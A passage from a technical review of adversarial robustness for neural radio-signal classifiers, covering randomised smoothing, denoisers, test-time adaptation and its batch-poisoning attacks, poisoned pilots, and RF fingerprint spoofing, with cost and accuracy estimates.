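| 100,000 | 2.4 s | 2.8 J | 3.81σ | Not given |

A prediction from 100 copies fits within a 9 ms SINCGARS hop, while a certificate from 100,000 copies takes 270 hops. A radio in the field seldom needs the certificate, because the smoothed classifier is equally robust whether or not anyone measures the radius for a particular signal. Engineers can certify a test set in the laboratory and leave the radio to make only predictions. A certificate in the field would mainly help an operator who wants to know how far to trust one important classification.

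Clear signals need even fewer copies. By the statistical test that Cohen and colleagues use for prediction, eleven unanimous votes are enough for 99.9% confidence, because two equally likely classes would produce this result less than once in a thousand times. Processing eleven copies takes 0.26 ms and 0.31 mJ. A radio could use more copies only when the first eleven disagree, with a slightly stricter threshold to allow for the repeated testing. An attacker can exploit this with a perturbation that splits the vote almost evenly, slowing the classifier or making it abstain.

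### The guarantee in decibels

The certified radius is small by radio standards. A window of 1,024 complex samples with power 1 has a length of 32. Noise with σ = 0.25 in each I and Q value has a power of 0.125, which is 9 dB below the signal. If 99% of the noisy copies agree, the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58, and the largest perturbation it covers has a perturbation-to-signal ratio of

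20 · log₁₀(0.58 / 32) ≈ −35 dB

Such a perturbation changes each value by 0.013 if it is spread evenly over the window. The HyperAdv attacker could change each value by 0.05 and reach −23 dB, which is about fifteen times as much power.

| σ per I and Q value | Added noise relative to signal | Certified at 99% agreement | Certified if 100,000 copies all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −17.0 dB | −42.8 dB | −38.5 dB |
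| 0.25 | −9.0 dB | −34.8 dB | −30.5 dB |
| 0.50 | −3.0 dB | −28.8 dB | −24.5 dB |
| 1.00 | +3.0 dB | −22.8 dB | −18.5 dB |

Certifying against the HyperAdv attacker at 99% agreement would therefore take noise about twice as strong as the signal. Sandler et al. and Flowers et al. used perturbations at −14 and −8 dB, which are stronger than any the table covers.

The gap between the power of the noise and that of the certified perturbation depends only on the window length N and the level of agreement. At 99% agreement, the certified perturbation has 5.4/(2N) of the noise's power, which puts it 26 dB below the noise for 1,024 samples and 17 dB below for 128. A longer window therefore needs stronger noise for the same guarantee in decibels. Cohen and colleagues answered a similar objection about large images by arguing that a larger image stays recognisable under stronger noise. A longer radio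 window also tolerates stronger noise as long as the extra samples help the classifier, but O'Shea and colleagues found little benefit beyond 512 to 1,024 samples.

Smoothing also lowers clean accuracy, because the classifier has to classify noisy inputs. On ImageNet, σ = 0.25 gave 67% clean accuracy and 49% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5. Certified accuracy counts only answers that are correct and guaranteed. Raising σ to 1 extended the guarantee to a radius of 3, but clean accuracy fell to 44% and certified accuracy at that radius was 12%.

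In radio, the loss depends on reception quality. Noise at σ = 0.25 lowers an SNR of 10 dB to 6.5 dB and one of 30 dB to 9 dB, so it removes most of the advantage of a strong signal. The compact network by Tridgell and colleagues can still recognise the modulation family at these reduced SNRs, so smoothing may suit a monitor that needs only the family.

Randomised smoothing looks much less suitable for fingerprinting. Smoothing at σ = 0.25 would leave every signal with a signal-to-noise ratio below 10 dB, where both fingerprinting networks that Peng and colleagues compared were already losing accuracy. Training on noisy signals might help, but the noise would still be far stronger than the small hardware distortions that the network has to detect.

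### Smoothing and filtering radio signals

Kim and colleagues applied smoothing to their modulation classifier because it requires no knowledge of the attack. They describe it as adding noisy copies to the training set, which adds no computation at run time but does not by itself produce a certificate. They also argue that smoothing raises the noise level only slightly, because received signals already contain noise. This is true when little noise is added or reception is poor, but not when the signal is strong and the added noise is large enough for a useful certificate.

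Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested smoothing more fully in *Filtered Randomized Smoothing*, combining it with a low-pass filter. They used the RadioML 2016.10A dataset and an early convolutional classifier. When they split the signals into 128 frequency steps, most of the clean signals' energy lay below step 15, while the perturbations spread over a much wider range. A filter that removes the higher frequencies should therefore remove more of the perturbation than of the signal.

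Averaged over ten of the eleven modulation schemes, the filter weakened the signal by 1.2 dB and the perturbation by 2.4 dB, a modest difference. On the eleventh, single-sideband AM, it weakened the signal by 9.8 dB and the perturbation by only 3.0 dB, because that scheme puts its energy on one side of the carrier and the filter treats both sides alike. Accuracy under attack improved much more than expected from these figures. Training on filtered signals raised it by about 20%, and filtering during both training and use worked better than adding the filter only after training. The retrained network may have stopped relying on weak high-frequency patterns, which are the easiest to corrupt.

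Combining noise with the filter raised accuracy by an average of 19.37% under a single-step attack and 18.21% under PGD. Adversarial training helped against the weakest attacks but lost its effect against stronger ones. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues do not say whether they computed these attacks through the filter. An attacker who knew about the filter could keep the perturbation at low frequencies, and the spectrum-focused attacks described earlier already control which frequencies contain a perturbation's energy.

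The certified results avoid that doubt, because a certificate has to cover an attacker who stays within the filter's passband. If the filter comes before the added noise, the radius is

R = R_smoothing / L

where L is the most by which the filter can enlarge any difference between two signals. An ordinary low-pass filter passes the lowest frequencies unchanged, so L is 1 and the filter doesn't directly increase the radius.

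Filtering after adding the noise is more useful. The guarantee still depends on the full σ, but the classifier receives only the noise that passes the filter, roughly a third of it with the cut-off at step 20. A designer could therefore add almost three times as much noise power for the same effect on the classifier, which would extend the guarantee by four or five decibels. In the example above, −35 dB would become about −30 dB. This advantage exists only when the signal occupies a small part of the sampled band.

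Zhang, Zhong and colleagues used 10,000 copies for each certificate and conclude that the filtered version has higher certified accuracy than plain smoothing. They show the comparison only as a graph and give no timings. The strength of their guarantee depends on whether their noise level of 0.001 is a standard deviation or a variance. They use σ as a standard deviation in their formulas, which means even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only 0.0032, less than the weakest attack they tested, at 0.005. In the text, they call the value a variance, which would put the limit at 0.10 and cover all their attacks.

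The filter itself requires very little computation. A second-order filter takes about five multiplications for each I value and each Q value, or roughly 10,000 for a window of 1,024 samples, compared with 182,000 for the small network by Soltani and colleagues.

### Running many copies at once

The times above assume that the receiver classifies the noisy copies one after another, but the copies are independent, so a chip with ten classifier circuits would finish ten times sooner using about the same total energy. The streaming chip that Tridgell and colleagues built completes 488,000 classifications per second, so it could process 100 copies in 0.2 ms and 100,000 in 0.2 s. At 100 copies per window, it could smooth one window in four at 20 million samples per second. It would also have to generate about a billion Gaussian random numbers per second, which takes extra circuitry.

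Smoothing also suits GPUs better than ordinary classification does, because the noisy copies of a single window fill a batch immediately, with no need to wait for successive windows. At the 30,000 classifications per second that Tridgell and colleagues reported for a desktop GPU, 100 copies would take 3.3 ms.

Larger networks are slower. Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 s to predict from 100 copies with a 50-layer image network, and 110 s to certify one photograph on a desktop GPU. These figures explain why smoothing is thought to be slow, but each copy took over a millisecond, about fifty times as long as a classification on the FPGA in the table.

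Energy is a limit only when smoothing runs continuously. If the FPGA used all the energy in an assumed 50 watt-hour battery, it could make 64 million smoothed predictions from 100 copies each, or 64,000 certificates. One such prediction per second would use under 3 milliwatts on average. At 20 million samples per second, 19,500 windows arrive each second, and smoothing them all would take 55 watts, far more than a handheld radio can supply.

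### Autoencoders and diffusion models

Purification is instead an attempt to restore the signal before classification. One way is to use an autoencoder, a network that compresses the signal into fewer numbers and rebuilds it from them. An autoencoder trained to turn noisy signals into clean ones may also remove an adversarial perturbation. It runs once per window, so if it is about as large as the classifier, it roughly doubles the time and energy needed to classify each window.

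*A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews several earlier radio defences of this general kind. One suppresses high-frequency parts of the signal with a homomorphic filter and varies the training data. Another rebuilds the signal so that it keeps its meaning and physical consistency, and a third repairs the signal using entries from a learned list. Liu and colleagues argue that under strong attacks, errors in the rebuilding and list-matching steps can spread to the final answer.

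Simple processing can disrupt a perturbation if the attacker didn't account for that processing. In *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that converting attacked images back to ordinary whole-number colour values made about 38% of the attacks fail. An anti-aliasing filter, which smooths sharp differences between pixels, raised accuracy to 55.85%. Adesina and colleagues cite a related result from radio, where perturbations computed against a classifier of raw samples did not necessarily fool one that used frequencies. Neither result shows what happens if the attacker includes the extra step when computing the perturbation.

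Diffusion models are more powerful but much slower, because they remove noise step by step and each step needs a full pass through a large network. In training, the network learns to reverse a process that adds noise to clean images in many stages. To purify an image, the defender first adds noise to dilute the perturbation, then uses the network to remove noise until a clean-looking image remains. The defender has to add enough noise that the perturbation doesn't survive, but too much can turn the image into one of a different class.

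*NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) timed several methods on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU. *DBLP* (Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah, 2025) used distillation, which trains a faster model to imitate the many-step process in very few steps.

| Method for ImageNet images | Time per image | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| 620 steps, eight runs | 46.98 s | Nguyen and colleagues |
| 200 steps | 15.88 s | Nguyen and colleagues |
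| DiffPure, 100 steps | 4.13 s | Nguyen and colleagues |
| NADD, 29 steps | 1.08 s | Nguyen and colleagues |
| DiffPure | about 53 s | Huang and colleagues |
| DBLP, distilled | about 0.2 s | Huang and colleagues |

The two measured times for DiffPure, the best-known method, differ by a factor of 13, so times from different papers are not comparable. Dai and colleagues combine their filter with a model that sharpens images, and report an average speed-up of 44 times over other diffusion defences. Purification has become faster, but a receiver sampling at 20 million samples per second collects almost 4,000 windows of 1,024 samples in 0.2 s.

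These times are weak evidence about radio, though, because the images are far larger than radio windows. A colour image of 256 × 256 pixels contains 196,608 values, 96 times as many as a window of 1,024 I/Q samples. If computation time fell in proportion, 0.2 s would become about 2 ms. The real figure depends on the network and the processor, and cannot be determined from the cited image studies.

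Classification accuracy on purified images under attack is also uncertain. AutoAttack, a standard test, combines two variants of PGD that set their step size automatically, an attack that minimises the change needed to fool the classifier, and an attack that uses only the classifier's outputs. An input normally counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Nguyen and colleagues report 44.23% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack and call it a record. Huang and colleagues report 74.8% with the same limit on how much each pixel can change. A gap that large probably reflects differences in how the teams attacked the purifiers as well as in how good the purifiers are.

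Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, show how much DiffPure's measured robustness depends on the attack used to test it. The original evaluation gave 70.64% accuracy under attack on small images. Later teams attacked the full system more carefully and found about 46%, and 16.8% when they also held the model's randomness fixed.

Liu and Wei also found that purified images were about three times as far from the original as the attacked ones, contrary to the usual explanation that purification moves an attacked image back towards the original. They attribute the real gain in robustness to compression. With the randomness fixed, the purification model mapped a neighbourhood of similar images with a radius of 1.0 into one with a radius of 0.24, so a small change to the input changed what the classifier received by less.

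### A one-pass denoiser for radio signals

The denoiser that Liu and colleagues built in 2026 is the clearest example of purification without many steps. It borrows from JiT (Just image Transformers), a diffusion model that predicts the clean image directly. The network divides a 1,024-sample window into 64 segments of 16 samples and represents each segment as 256 numbers. Six transformer layers compare the segments with one another, and a final layer rebuilds the window.

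In training, the network receives mixtures of a clean signal x and Gaussian noise η:

x_t = t·x + (1 − t)·η

At t = 0 the input is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the clean signal. The network predicts x, and training minimises the error in the direction from noise to signal. This is equivalent to minimising

‖predicted x − x‖² / (1 − t)²

so mistakes on nearly clean inputs count most. The network never receives an attacked signal during training.

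To defend the classifier, the receiver passes the signal through the denoiser once, without adding noise, and classifies the result. It also supplies a value of t, which Liu and colleagues call the start time. A lower value makes the network treat the input as noisier and change it more. They tested this defence on the 24 modulation schemes of RadioML 2018.01A at a single SNR of 10 dB, so even the "clean" signals contained noise.

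| Start time | Clean accuracy | PGD, limit 0.100 | AutoAttack, limit 0.100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.700 | 37.69% | 38.97% | 32.33% |
| 0.800 | 53.50% | 44.97% | 41.00% |
| 0.850 (chosen) | 70.00% | 42.30% | 46.73% |
| 0.900 | 80.39% | 37.89% | 49.30% |

They chose 0.850 as a fixed setting for unknown attacks. They compared the denoiser with a network trained against PGD with a limit of 0.16. The denoiser was more accurate by about 6.5 percentage points on clean signals and at least 7 points under PGD at a limit of 0.100, which they report as relative improvements of 10.20% and at least 20.58%.

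Clean accuracy was still rising at a start time of 0.900, which suggests that the denoiser lowers it by at least ten points at the chosen setting of 0.850. Part of this loss may arise because the network receives a signal scaled to 85% of its size when training at t = 0.85, but a full-size signal in use. A start time of 0.900 may also be the better choice. Against PGD with a perturbation limit of 0.100, a start time of 0.850 gives higher overall accuracy than 0.900 only if attackers perturb more than 70% of windows. Under AutoAttack, 0.900 was better on both measures.

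Training the denoiser took 1.21 GPU-hours, compared with 14.68 for adversarial training, because it needed no PGD steps. A unit could plausibly retrain it between missions.

Liu and colleagues do not report how long their denoiser takes to run, but its design allows a rough estimate. If its transformer layers have the usual proportions, it has about 4.7 million weights and needs about 315 million multiplications per window. Their classifier needs about 26 million, so the denoiser adds about as much computation as twelve extra classifications, much less than smoothing the same classifier with 100 copies. A chip that performs 1,000 multiplications per cycle at 250 MHz would take about 1.3 ms to denoise a window. That is short enough for a SINCGARS hop but 25 times too slow to purify every window at 20 million samples per second.

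### Whether the attacks included the denoiser

The results under AutoAttack raise a more serious problem than speed. AutoAttack is meant to be a harder test than PGD, yet the system scored higher under AutoAttack, with 46.73% against 42.30% at the chosen setting. At a start time of 0.900, the difference grew to more than eleven percentage points.

This is probably because Liu and colleagues computed the attacks against the classifier alone and then passed the attacked signals through the denoiser. Their description of an attack mentions only the classifier, and they never report computing one through the denoiser. AutoAttack is the stronger test only for the system it attacks. It counts a perturbation that barely fools the classifier as a success, but the denoiser can easily undo such a perturbation.

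The other attacks fit this pattern. MIM, a version of PGD with momentum, did the most damage, reducing accuracy to 34.60% at a limit of 0.100 and to 22.83% at 0.200. It is known for perturbations that carry over to other models. DeepFool and C&W, which search for very small changes, left accuracy at 60% or more even in their strongest versions. At a start time of 0.700, PGD and two similar attacks with a limit of 0.100 left accuracy slightly above its clean level of about 38%. The difference is small enough to be chance, but an attack on the whole system should have lowered accuracy considerably.

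The published scores therefore measure performance against an attacker who knows the classifier but not the denoiser. This is realistic if the denoiser stays secret, but less so once an enemy captures a radio. An adaptive test would be easy to run. The denoiser is a single network with no randomness at run time, so an attacker can compute gradients through it and the classifier together.

Denoised smoothing, which Nguyen and colleagues and Liu and Wei describe, could also give the denoiser a guarantee that doesn't depend on the choice of attack. The denoiser, already trained to handle Gaussian noise, would clean each noisy copy before the classifier votes on it. Each copy would take about thirteen times as long as a plain classification, so 100 copies would take about 130 ms on the chip assumed above. The certified radius would still follow the same formula.

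## Changing channels and models that adapt in the field

Researchers tested most of the defences described so far on signals from the same dataset they had used for training. Signals in the field differ from the training data, which lowers a model's accuracy even without an attack. *Zero-Shot Dynamic Neural Network Adaptation in Tactical Wireless Systems* (Rifat, Ashdown and colleagues, 2023) cites two measurements of this effect. Fingerprinting accuracy may fall by 30% when the test recordings are made days after the training recordings. The accuracy of a network that detects antenna beams may fall by up to 65% when the antenna or the receiver's orientation changes.

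### How radio data shift

A distribution shift is a change in the data between training and use, and in radio it has many causes. A signal among buildings may arrive only as reflections, which produces Rayleigh fading, while a strong direct path produces the milder Rician fading. *Deep Domain-Adversarial Adaptation for Automatic Modulation Classification under Channel Variability* (2025) studies classifiers under both. Movement adds Doppler shifts, other transmitters add interference, and a receiver's circuits change with temperature and supply voltage.

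*Signal Classification Recovery Across Domains Using Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) separately examines a change in noise level, a change from simulated to real signals at the same signal-to-noise ratio, and both changes together. The combined case is the closest to what happens when a radio leaves the laboratory.

Retraining on field signals would help, but they arrive without labels. A monitor can record thousands of windows a second, but there is no ground truth for which modulation an opponent used, and a person can't label I/Q samples by eye as they could a photograph.

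A change of channel can probably disable a defence as well as lower clean accuracy. The Loughborough group's classifier rejects signals that score below a threshold set using clean signals from one dataset. If a new channel lowers all the scores, the receiver will reject far more clean signals than intended. Liu and colleagues' denoiser learned what clean signals look like in RadioML 2018.01A, so it might try to remove an unfamiliar echo.

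### Test-time adaptation

Test-time adaptation updates a deployed model on unlabelled incoming data. Xiao and Snoek (2024), in *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time*, review more than 400 papers on it. Two techniques matter most here, and both act on a network's batch normalisation layers, which rescale each feature a:

output = γ · (a − μ) / √(σ² + a small constant) + β

During training, μ and σ² are the feature's mean and variance over a batch of signals, and the network learns the scale γ and offset β. An ordinary deployed network keeps the training values of all four.

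The simpler technique recalculates μ and σ² from incoming signals. Suppose a feature averaged 2 in training with a standard deviation of 1, and a new channel lowers the average to 1. With the stored mean, a typical signal now gives −1 instead of 0 before scaling. The new mean brings it back to 0, so later layers receive values in the range they were trained on.

The other technique, introduced by *Tent* (2020), adjusts γ and β to make the network's answers more confident. It minimises the entropy

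H = −Σ p_c ln p_c

where p_c is the score for class c. Scores of 0.6 and 0.4 have an entropy of 0.67, and scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.33. The calculation needs no label, so it can also make a wrong answer more confident.

Rifat, Ashdown and colleagues applied both techniques to modulation classification. They kept all the other weights fixed, because changing every weight could make the network unstable and prevent it from returning to its original state. They also penalised variation in entropy within a batch, because entropy alone was an unreliable sign of a new channel. Entropy usually, but not always, rose at noise levels the network had not been trained on.

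In one experiment, a residual network was trained on RadioML 2018.01A signals at a single SNR, 10 or 20 dB, and tested at others. Adaptation raised accuracy by up to 24% on weak signals without new labels, which explains its appeal to designers of tactical radios. But with only 32 signals to adapt on, accuracy fell at SNRs of 6 dB and above. A simpler network gained up to 22% on weak signals but lost accuracy on stronger ones, even with 256 signals to adapt on.

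The comparison favours adaptation because a network trained at one SNR is an easy baseline to beat. Training at all expected SNRs would remove much of this shift in advance. The experiment also changed only the noise level, so it doesn't show how well adaptation works with new fading or a new receiver.

*Channel-Selective Normalization for Label-Shift Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) warns that recalculated normalisation statistics sometimes fail catastrophically when the mix of classes changes. At 20 million samples per second, a batch of 64 windows of 1,024 samples lasts 3.3 ms, so one busy transmitter could fill it with a single modulation scheme. Normalisation would then subtract whatever those signals have in common, which may include the features that identify the scheme.

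### How a few signals corrupt the rest

An ordinary network classifies each signal separately, but if it uses a mean and variance calculated across a batch, each signal affects how the others are classified. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) exploited this in image classifiers with their Distribution Invading Attack (DIA), described in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*. Ten malicious images in a batch of 200 could make the classifier assign a chosen wrong label to a chosen, unmodified image in over 92% of trials. In a classifier that recalculated its statistics, twenty malicious images raised the error rate on the other images from 48% to 79%.

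*ADA* (Rifat, De Lucia and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to radio. DIA needs the correct labels of the other signals, which a radio attacker seldom has, so the ADA attack (Adversarial Dynamic Adaptation) uses a different loss. One term pulls the features of the unperturbed signals towards their common average in the network's second-to-last layer, where different modulation schemes should lie far apart. A second term makes the network classify the perturbed signals with high confidence, so that a filter for uncertain signals will let them through.

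The attacker perturbs about 13 signals in a batch of 64, or 20%, and refines the perturbations over 100 PGD steps. These perturbations affect the other 51 signals through the statistics shared across the batch. For example, if the 13 signals raise a feature by two standard deviations, the mean used for all 64 rises by about 0.4 standard deviations.

The attacked models were a residual network and a plain convolutional network, both trained on RadioML 2018.01A at an SNR of 10 dB and adapted at SNRs from −10 to 20 dB. The adaptation method was Tent, EATA (which ignores high-entropy signals) or RoTTA (which is designed for changing conditions). The results include only the unperturbed signals.

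| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 20% perturbed, largest difference | ADA did 20.3% more damage than DIA |
| 20% perturbed, EATA | ADA did 3.12% more damage than DIA |
| 10% perturbed, Tent | Accuracy 9.23% below that of the fixed network |
| 40% perturbed, all three methods | Accuracy no better than guessing |
| 25 PGD steps | Adapting could still beat the fixed network |

The percentages are presumably percentage points. The paper doesn't specify which adaptation method produced the 20.3% difference, though it calls Tent the most vulnerable. The difference with EATA is between two attacks, so its small size doesn't show that EATA kept the network safe. Rifat, De Lucia and colleagues attribute the small difference to the filter, which suggests that the term meant to get signals past the filter only partly worked.

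The attack did the most damage at high SNR, so adaptation added the most risk there. Adaptation also helped least at high SNR, because the fixed network already worked well.

The attacker knew the network's weights and could read the other signals in the batch, access that the paper suggests a malicious insider might have. It also added its perturbations directly to the received samples, with no channel in between. An outsider would have to predict the other signals, finish 100 PGD steps before the batch closed and transmit the perturbations over the air. An insider with that much access could perhaps do more damage by simpler means.

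This attack would be easier than an ordinary one in one respect: the attacker could perturb its own transmissions and would not have to align a perturbation with someone else's signal. A hostile radio could then disrupt a monitor's classification of other radios without altering their signals. The main open question is whether this works without read access. For images, *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) studies a more realistic setting that keeps the attacker's inputs separate from those of ordinary users.

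### Telling an attack from a new channel

A receiver has some physical basis for distinguishing natural channel effects from adversarial perturbations, because a natural channel changes a signal in the same way whichever classifier is used, while an adversarial perturbation depends on the network it targets.

Measuring power will rarely reveal the difference. The ADA perturbations shifted the noise floor by no more than 1%. If that figure refers to power, the perturbations were at least 20 dB below the noise, and at least 30 dB below the signal at an SNR of 10 dB. An estimate of noise power from 1,024 samples typically has a random error of about 3%, and averaging 13 such windows only reduces this to about 0.9%. In the field, the true noise level also drifts by more than 1%.

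Confidence is no better guide, because natural shift often makes a network uncertain, while ADA is designed to produce confident answers. An attacker can also imitate the expected shift. Wu, Jia and colleagues computed artificial snow and fog to hide their attack among images with real weather effects, and the attack succeeded in 64% to 84% of trials with 20 such images in a batch of 200. In radio, the equivalent would be a perturbation shaped like an ordinary echo.

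A slow attack is even harder to notice. *SATversary* (2025), a study of satellite fingerprinting, demonstrates poisoning in which one transmitter's message header gradually changes to resemble another's. A fingerprint library that is updated as hardware ages has to accept small changes, which an attacker can accumulate into a false identity.

The best evidence of an attack comes from pilots, signals whose content the receiver knows in advance. The receiver can use them to estimate the channel, subtract the predicted signal from the received one, and check whether the remainder looks like noise. This works only on a friendly link, and it would miss an attack that perturbs only the data.

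### Meta-learning and a few labelled signals

Pilots can also supply labels for adaptation. In *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift*, Owfi, Bamdad and colleagues (2025) combine pilot-based adaptation with training against many attacks. They describe their method as the first to address attacks and distribution shift together in modulation classification.

The offline phase uses meta-learning, which trains a network to learn quickly from little data. Each round takes one attack method and one surrogate network, and splits the resulting attacked signals into two sets. The method updates a temporary copy of the weights θ on the support set, then changes the original weights so that the updated copy does well on the query set:

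θ′ = θ − α · ∇L_support(θ)

θ ← θ − β · ∇L_query(θ′)

Here α and β are step sizes. The result is a set of starting weights that should need only a few updates to handle a new attack.

The online phase uses domain adaptation. A second small network, the discriminator, learns to tell whether a signal's features come from the old dataset or the new channel. The classifier learns to make the two indistinguishable while still classifying labelled signals correctly, so it minimises

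L_old + L_pilots − L_discriminator

The first two terms are the classification losses on the original training data and on the few labelled pilots. Unlabelled field signals contribute to the loss through the discriminator.

Owfi and colleagues trained classifiers on RadioML 2016.10A and adapted them to RadioML 2018.01A, using seven modulation schemes found in both. They combined five attack methods with eleven surrogate networks, trained on 50 of the 55 combinations and tested on the other five. The table gives the share of attacked signals from RadioML 2018.01A that each classifier misclassified. Random guessing among the seven schemes would misclassify 85.7%.

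| Offline training | No adaptation | Domain adaptation, 5 labelled signals per scheme | Domain adaptation, 10 per scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 81.2% | 77.1% |
| Clean signals | 79.6% | 62.4% | 56.1% |
| Adversarial training | 66.0% | 55.8% | 52.0% |
| Meta-learning on many attacks | 53.6% | 46.5% | 39.1% |

A network trained only on clean signals did just six points better than guessing on the new dataset. Some robustness carried over from adversarial training, and more from meta-learning. Most of the improvement came from the offline phase. With ten labelled signals per scheme, ordinary fine-tuning of the meta-learned network gave an error of 45.2%, so domain adaptation reduced the error by a further six points.

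The best accuracy is still only 61%, and the test was favourable. The test attacks were new combinations, but each of the five attack methods had eleven combinations and only five combinations were held out in total, so every method had also appeared in training. Owfi and colleagues computed the attacks on surrogate models, so an adaptive attack on the adapted classifier could do more damage. They report errors only on attacked signals, so any loss of accuracy on clean signals is unknown.

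The meta-learned network adapted in 0.464 s using five labelled signals per scheme. To reach roughly the same accuracy, the adversarially trained network needed 15 signals per scheme and 1.749 s, and the network trained on clean signals needed 26 signals per scheme and 2.892 s. Training beforehand took longer with meta-learning, at 610 s compared with 420 s for the adversarially trained network and 382 s for the one trained on clean signals. The paper does not specify the processor, so adaptation could be much slower on a field radio.

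The classifier takes 0.464 s to adapt, which is far longer than the channel's coherence time in a fast vehicle. However, it only has to adapt when the type of surroundings changes, for example when the vehicle leaves a town, and a vehicle at 100 km/h covers only 13 metres in that time.

Some receivers that decode data adapt to each block of a transmission. *Geometric Inductive Biases for Semi-Supervised Equalization* (2026) describes one that takes 5,000 training steps per block, a heavy computational load for real-time use, according to the paper. *Online Learning via Learned Latent Bayesian Tracking* (2026) reports adaptation on the order of milliseconds in a neural WiFi receiver, using real radios and an ordinary processor, so computation is not always an obstacle to real-time adaptation.

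Labels are harder to get. Five signals in each of seven schemes make 35 windows, or about 36,000 samples. Sending these takes 1.8 ms at 20 million samples per second but 0.7 s at 50,000, and may reveal the transmitter's position. *Ten Years of Deep Learning for Wireless Communications* (2026) also identifies the use of wireless resources as the distinctive difficulty of adaptation. Domain adaptation also needs the original training data in the field. At two bytes per value, the data for the seven schemes in RadioML 2016.10A takes up about 72 megabytes. This is easy to store, but if an enemy captured the radio, the data would help them build a surrogate model.

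### Poisoned pilots

Attackers can also target the pilots themselves. *Transfer-based Adversarial Poisoning Attacks for Online (MIMO-)Deep Receviers* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) simulates attacks on neural receivers that retrain on 200 pilot symbols before decoding 50,000 data symbols. Because the pilot pattern is fixed, the attacker can collect pilots in advance and train a surrogate model on them. The attacker then perturbs later pilots, and the receiver learns from the corrupted versions.

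The attacker didn't need the receiver's weights. At an SNR of 15 dB on a changing channel, the attack worsened one receiver's symbol error rate by 1.40 dB and its meta-learned version's by 2.0 dB. If these are decibels of the error rate itself, errors rose by about 40% and 60%. When the simulation also included distorting hardware, the meta-learned version's error rate worsened by 3.09 dB, which on the same assumption means errors about doubled. On a static channel, meta-learning made almost no difference to how much the attack raised the error rate.

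Using 1,000 pilots instead of 200 reduced the damage, but the meta-learned receiver still did worse under attack than the ordinary one. A model that learns quickly from a few examples also learns quickly from corrupted ones. The classifier that Owfi and colleagues built could have the same weakness, although its offline training included attacked signals. Their simulated attacker perturbed signals to cause immediate errors and did not try to corrupt the adaptation.

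### Fixed or adapting

A defence for field use has to work on channels that its designers did not test, and if it updates itself, the updates must be hard for an attacker to manipulate. Incoming signals can't change a fixed model, so it avoids the risk of manipulated updates, but its designers can prepare it for untested channels only by training it on a wide range of channels, noise levels and receivers.

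A fixed model also keeps the weights that were tested in the laboratory. Robust accuracy and the certified accuracy of a smoothed classifier apply only to those weights. Both have to be measured again after an update, but a radio in the field has no labelled test set for its new channel.

Adaptation reverses the trade-off of adversarial training, gaining accuracy in ordinary batches and losing it in attacked ones. If it gains G points over a fixed model in ordinary batches and loses D points in attacked ones, it improves average accuracy while the share of attacked batches stays below G / (G + D). As a rough illustration, let D be the 9.23% that Tent lost when attackers perturbed a tenth of the batch. The limit is then 72% of batches with the largest reported gain of 24 points, and 18% with a gain of only 2 points. A radio that adapts only when its fixed model is clearly failing would avoid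 much of the risk, but an attacker might cause the failure to trigger an update.

Designers can also limit what an update may change. Wu, Jia and colleagues mixed the stored training statistics with the new ones:

μ = τ · μ_training + (1 − τ) · μ_new

At τ = 0.6, the classifier kept its accuracy on shifted images, and the shift in the mean in the example above would shrink from 0.4 to 0.16 standard deviations. Combined with an adversarially trained network, this setting lowered the success rate of attacks using 20 malicious images to about 20%, though attacks using more could still succeed. *MedBN* (2024), a later defence for images, mainly considers an attacker who knows the adaptation method, the defence and the whole batch, and radio defences should be tested against the same kind of attacker.

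Other designs restrict adaptation to save computing resources, but the same restrictions could improve security. *How Big Should a Wireless Foundation Model Be?* (2026) uses pilot signals to update only about 11% of a model's weights and resets those weights when the type of channel changes, so a poisoned update would last only until the next reset. *Rapid LoRA Aggregation for Wireless Channel Adaptation in Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting* (2026) combines small modules trained in advance for different channels. An attacker could influence how the modules are combined but not the modules themselves, and engineers could test many of the possible combinations before a mission.

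On present evidence, a broadly trained fixed model is the safer starting point for a monitor that receives no trustworthy labels. Adapting the model is easier to justify on a friendly link, provided the attacker cannot predict the link's pilot signals.

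## What a general defence for wireless tasks would have to satisfy

Whether a general defence for wireless tasks exists depends on what "general" means. A defence could work across different attacks, tasks, channels or hardware, which includes the radios at both ends of a link and the chip that runs the neural network. A defence that generalises in one of these respects does not necessarily generalise in the others.

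| General across | Meaning | Why it does not follow from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | It holds whatever the attacker transmits | One fingerprinting network coped with a changing channel but accepted an intruder's signals |
| Tasks | It protects different kinds of output | A denoiser can preserve a signal's modulation and remove the marks of its transmitter |
| Channels | It holds in surroundings absent from training | Adversarial training carried over only partly to an unfamiliar dataset in the tests by Owfi and colleagues |
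| Hardware | It holds when a radio or chip changes | A fingerprint depends on the receiver as well as the transmitter |

### Fingerprinting must reject strangers

A modulation classifier chooses from a short list of known schemes. A fingerprinting model that controls access to a radio network must also detect transmitters that are not on its list and were absent from its training data.

*An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting* (2025) tested this with six software-defined radios of the same model in an indoor laboratory. Four were legitimate transmitters, one was the access point that checked identities, and one was the attacker, about 2 metres from the access point. No pair had a direct line of sight. The attacker either replayed recordings of the legitimate radios or sent frames in the same format with its own hardware. It computed no perturbation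 and had no information about the network.

A network trained on frames with random data reached 99.95% accuracy in training but did much worse on signals recorded two hours later, when it labelled 98.71% of device 4's signals as device 3. A network trained on one repeated frame stayed accurate on later recordings, but when the attacker sent the same frame, it labelled 98.06% of the attacker's signals as device 4. The researchers conclude that the network had learned the pattern of the frame and the surroundings of the access point, along with the marks left by each device's hardware. An attacker in the same room can reproduce the frame and the surroundings without copying anyone's hardware.

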